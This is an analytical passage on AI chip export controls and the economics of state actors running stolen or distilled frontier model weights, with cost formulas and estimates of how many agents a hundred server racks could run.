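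The threshold also has the weakness that made the H20 possible, because it counts arithmetic but not memory. A data centre whose chips have strong memory relative to their arithmetic can therefore provide more inference before it needs a licence. In January the government used a bandwidth limit to decide which chips to sell to China, but in November it did not use one to decide how much computing China may rent.

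Better tracking would help more with smuggling than with renting. One bill before Congress would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips abroad, and Nvidia has said it will require some foreign cloud companies to install software that tracks their processors. Such a system could reveal that a chip had moved from Malaysia to China. If the chip stayed in Malaysia and a Chinese company used it through a local intermediary, the location would look correct, and inspectors would need the data centre's customer records to find out who was using the chip.

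## How far does a shortage of chips limit someone who already has the model?

Export controls cover chips, but a rival that downloads or steals a model's weights needs chips only to run the model, not to train it. A company that sells access to its model can refuse customers or monitor their requests, but it can do neither when someone runs a copy on their own machines. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of AI models and found none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. The main limit on such a state may be how many chips it can get.

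### What a copy saves

Ord argued in early 2025 that inference scaling makes stolen weights less valuable. In his scenario, training compute stays at about GPT-4's level while inference compute per task grows a hundredfold. A thief then saves only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, and that cost was falling about fourfold a year. Anyone running the model at the scale of today's leading models would spend far more on inference than on training.

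Heavier inference also reduces the number of copies that can run. Dario Amodei estimated that the chips used to train a leading model could afterwards run millions of copies of it. If each task takes 100 times as much inference, those chips could run only tens of thousands. Ord notes that they could equally run the original number of copies at a hundredth of the speed. Openly published weights become less valuable, because their users have to pay for the heavier inference themselves.

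How much a thief saves depends on how much the thief uses the model:

share of total cost saved = training cost / (training cost + cost per task × number of tasks)

For an invented model that cost $500 million to train, the formula gives:

| Number of tasks | Share saved at $1 per task | Share saved at $100 per task |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 99.8% |
| 1 million | 99.8% | 83% |
| 1 billion | 33% | 0.5% |

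The hundredfold rise in inference costs matters little to someone with 10,000 tasks, but someone with a billion tasks would have to spend $100 billion on inference whether or not they stole the model. The formula also values the weights at the cost of training a replacement, which understates their value to a group that could never have trained the model.

Ord's assumption about training has not held up. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Much of that growth came before Ord wrote, and there was a dip in 2025, when OpenAI used less computing to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 because it was concentrating on post-training. But Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next flagship model to use more than GPT-4.5, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes the slowdown as a pause caused partly by a lack of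 chips.

Poleg's *The price of the frontier* finds that the record cost of a training run grew roughly tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026, about doubling each year. Since a dollar also buys 49% more chip performance each year, the computing used in the largest runs probably grew about threefold a year, which is slower than the long-run trend.

A thief also avoids the cost of the experiments that led to the final training run. Epoch AI reports that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments. A copied model includes the improvements from the experiments that worked, although the thief doesn't learn what those experiments were.

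Ord's argument applies only to inference run when someone uses the model. He treats inference during training as a separate case, with less clear effects. When a developer trains a model on the results of heavy inference, the weights retain the benefit, and a thief gets it without repeating the computation. Developers now use inference in both ways, so someone who steals a model in 2026 avoids much more computing than Ord's scenario implied, but still needs a lot of it to run the model on hard tasks.

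Ord's later paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, gives a reason to expect this cost to remain. He estimates that matching the gain from 100 times as much inference takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. He therefore expects most future gains from reinforcement learning to need many more reasoning tokens. Epoch AI replied that the estimate relies on a few points from a chart with no numbers on its horizontal axis, and that better training methods can change the slope considerably.

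### How many agents a hundred racks can run

No published study of weight theft seems to estimate how many chips a thief would need to use a model at scale. RAND, in its study of how to protect model weights, stresses the investment in data, algorithms and computing that they embody. A rough estimate is possible from the figures for Kimi K2.6 that Epoch AI published in May. They cover 27,000 racks of GB200s and 21,000 racks of GB300s, and assume that each user gets 35 tokens a second:

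sessions per rack = total output tokens per second / (48,000 × 35)

| Input per request | Sessions per rack | Sessions on 100 racks |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 12,000 | 1.2 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 3,600 | 360,000 |
| 128,000 tokens | 300 | 30,000 |

A hundred racks hold 7,200 chips, or 0.2% of those in the estimate. With long inputs, these chips could run about 30,000 agents. Running day and night, the agents would work as many hours as 126,000 people with 40-hour weeks, although an hour of an agent's work may be worth much more or much less than an hour of a person's.

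The figure of 30,000 leaves out caching, so it is too low for agents. With caching, memory would become the limit. A GB200 rack has 13.4 terabytes of memory, enough for Kimi's weights and the stored context of about 2,900 sessions of 128,000 tokens. Caching could therefore raise the number of agents severalfold, but at most about tenfold.

A hundred racks could run fewer copies of a larger model. GPT-5.5 scored eight points higher than Kimi K2.6 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and OpenAI charged 7.5 times as much per output token. Epoch AI guesses that half of OpenAI's price is profit margin and that Moonshot sells Kimi close to cost. If so, GPT-5.5 costs about 3.75 times as much to run as Kimi, and a hundred racks could run only about 8,000 copies of it with long inputs and no caching.

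If efficiency improves threefold a year, the hundred racks that run 30,000 agents today will run 90,000 in a year and 270,000 in two. By then, 11 racks will be enough for the original 30,000. But much of the threefold gain that *The Price of Progress* estimates comes from new models that need less computing to reach the same score. Someone who keeps running the same weights benefits only from better serving software.

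Some of that software is public. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology and Datasets* reports that companies working with the firm on its agent benchmark have contributed more than 50 improvements to programs that serve models. But to get the full threefold gain, the holder would have to replace the copied model with a newer or smaller one.

A large state could afford to rent a hundred racks, but few criminal groups could. At the late-November B200 rental price of $9.52 an hour per chip, the 7,200 chips would cost about $600 million a year. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* estimates that 16,000 of Huawei's 910C chips are roughly equivalent to 5,000 to 5,500 Blackwell chips, which would fill 70 to 76 racks. By the same conversion, the 100,000 910Cs that Huawei planned to make in 2025 would be equivalent to about 450 racks. The conversion is based on arithmetic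 at full precision, so Huawei's chips may do worse than it suggests at running agents, which depend heavily on memory and fast links between chips.

Smuggling adds to the supply. Epoch AI reports that American prosecutors have accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips towards China. Even at $50,000 a chip, that sum would buy seven times as many chips as the hundred racks contain.

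### Open-ended and bounded aims

*Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026), testimony to a US congressional commission, describes two kinds of reason for China to steal American AI. China could use a model for a tactical advantage, especially in cybersecurity, or use stolen technology to strengthen its own industry and weaken American companies' hold on world markets. These aims require very different numbers of chips.

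Building up an industry is an open-ended aim, as is matching a rival's research. More agents would always help, and the rival keeps adding them. By Stewart's figures, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If China had a perfect copy of the best American model and both countries used the same share of their chips to run it, China could run about a seventh as many agents. (Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad would narrow the gap.)

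Efficiency gains don't close this gap, because both sides get them. Suppose new chips alone kept raising the world's capacity for running agents 4.6-fold a year. Within two years, the owner of a hundred racks would fall from 0.2% to about 0.01% of the capacity in Epoch AI's estimate, even though efficiency gains would let them run nine times as many agents as before.

A rival trying to match a leading laboratory's research has to keep up with even faster growth. At the rate Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, a rival that drew level with OpenAI and then kept its use constant would have an eighth of OpenAI's use three months later. Monthly doubling can't last long, but a rival with a fixed stock of chips couldn't match even the growth in OpenAI's total computing power, which Epoch AI estimates was about fourfold a year.

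Someone with a limited goal needs the model to succeed only a certain number of times. Lohn gives the example of stealing a model to test it, which would take very few chips. When he testified in April 2026, Anthropic had not released its Mythos model to the public, so if the Chinese government wanted to know what the model could do, it would have had to steal it. Testing a model might take thousands of tasks, but not billions.

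Some attacks are also cheap. In a controlled test that Stewart describes, the open model GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. At November's prices, $1,000 rents a single B200 for a little over four days. No realistic limit on a country's chip imports would prevent an attack that needs so little computing, and better security at American laboratories wouldn't either, because anyone can download GLM-5.3.

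Inference scaling can even help a model's owner who has few chips, if they also have few tasks. Ord points out that someone could use a very large amount of inference on a small number of important problems. The owner of a hundred racks could assign 1,000 agents to each of 30 problems, far more than an ordinary paying customer would use. The usual limits on repeated attempts would still apply.

When a holder has too few chips for a bounded aim, efficiency gains shorten the wait. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a holder with a tenth of the necessary chips waits about two years, and one with a hundredth waits about four. Costs in dollars may fall faster. Epoch AI imagines that the first AI able to reproduce the web interface of a complex economic model does so for $50,000. At the fastest rate in its range, the job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

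The line between the two kinds of aim can shift during a conflict. Finding one flaw in a piece of software is a bounded task, but finding new flaws as defenders repair the old ones has no end point. If the defenders have newer models and more chips, they may fix every flaw the copied model can find before its holder can run it widely. Defenders lose much of this advantage if they install repairs slowly. Lohn testified that writing repairs is easier than installing them in systems that people cannot readily shut down or restart.

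### Smaller models, rented chips and waiting

Someone who has the model but is short of chips can distil it into a smaller one, which may keep much of its capability while needing far less computing per token. Developers routinely do this with their own models, and anyone with a copy of the weights can do it without the developer knowing.

Producing the answers used to train a smaller model takes little chip time. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) discusses Anthropic's report that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The researcher Nathan Lambert estimated that these contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, whereas one important training set for R1 had only about 6.4 billion. At Epoch AI's rates for Kimi, a hundred racks could generate 150 to 400 billion tokens in one to three hours with short inputs, or in two to five days with long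 ones. Training the smaller model would take further computing.

Using a smaller model could save a lot of computing. Li and Bye estimate that hardware able to run 30 to 170 million agents with the most capable models could run 1.9 billion with DeepSeek V4 Pro, or 11 to 63 times as many. Because the models differ in ability, these estimates don't show how much skill a smaller model would keep.

Epoch AI thinks that heavily distilled models are more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest, and that models below a certain size probably can't be good general agents, however they are trained. CNAS observes that Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than on abstract tests such as ARC-AGI. Distillation could explain that pattern, but so could developers choosing to spend scarce computing on commercially useful skills. Measuring the effect of distillation directly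 would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars.

A distilled model is therefore a better substitute when the holder needs one narrow skill than when it needs agents for long and varied work. Distillation may also make stealing the weights unnecessary. The Chinese companies in Anthropic's report had no access to Claude's weights. They trained on answers that Claude generated on the chips serving Anthropic's customers, which CNAS argues freed their own limited computing for other purposes.

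Someone without enough chips can rent them, as Chinese companies already rely on doing. A small, short rental may be enough for a bounded aim. Open-ended aims need large contracts that last for years, which are easier for regulators to notice and for the chips' owner to cancel. Lohn suggests that Beijing fears relying on foreign technology that others could cut off in a crisis. That would be a serious weakness in a rented workforce of agents, which a government might lose when it needed it most.

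Better hardware is also on the way. Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, reports that in Nvidia's measurements, its new Vera Rubin racks did up to 30 times as much agent work per megawatt as GB300 racks and cut the cost per token by a factor of 35. These are the seller's own best results, and the first figure is per megawatt, so it doesn't mean that one new rack replaces 30 old ones. Companies that can buy the new racks freely will also get most of the benefit first. A buyer under export controls may have to wait until the racks are easy to smuggle or rent, and by then the leading laboratories will probably have newer ones.

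A stolen model loses its advantage over open models while the thief waits for chips. In June, Stewart reported that open models were four months behind the best closed ones and that the gap had widened slightly. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cyber skills at six to seven months. If these gaps persist, someone who steals the best closed model and waits a year for cheaper chips will probably be able to download an equally good one before the chips arrive. The stolen model's lead is therefore useful mainly to a thief who already has the chips to run it.
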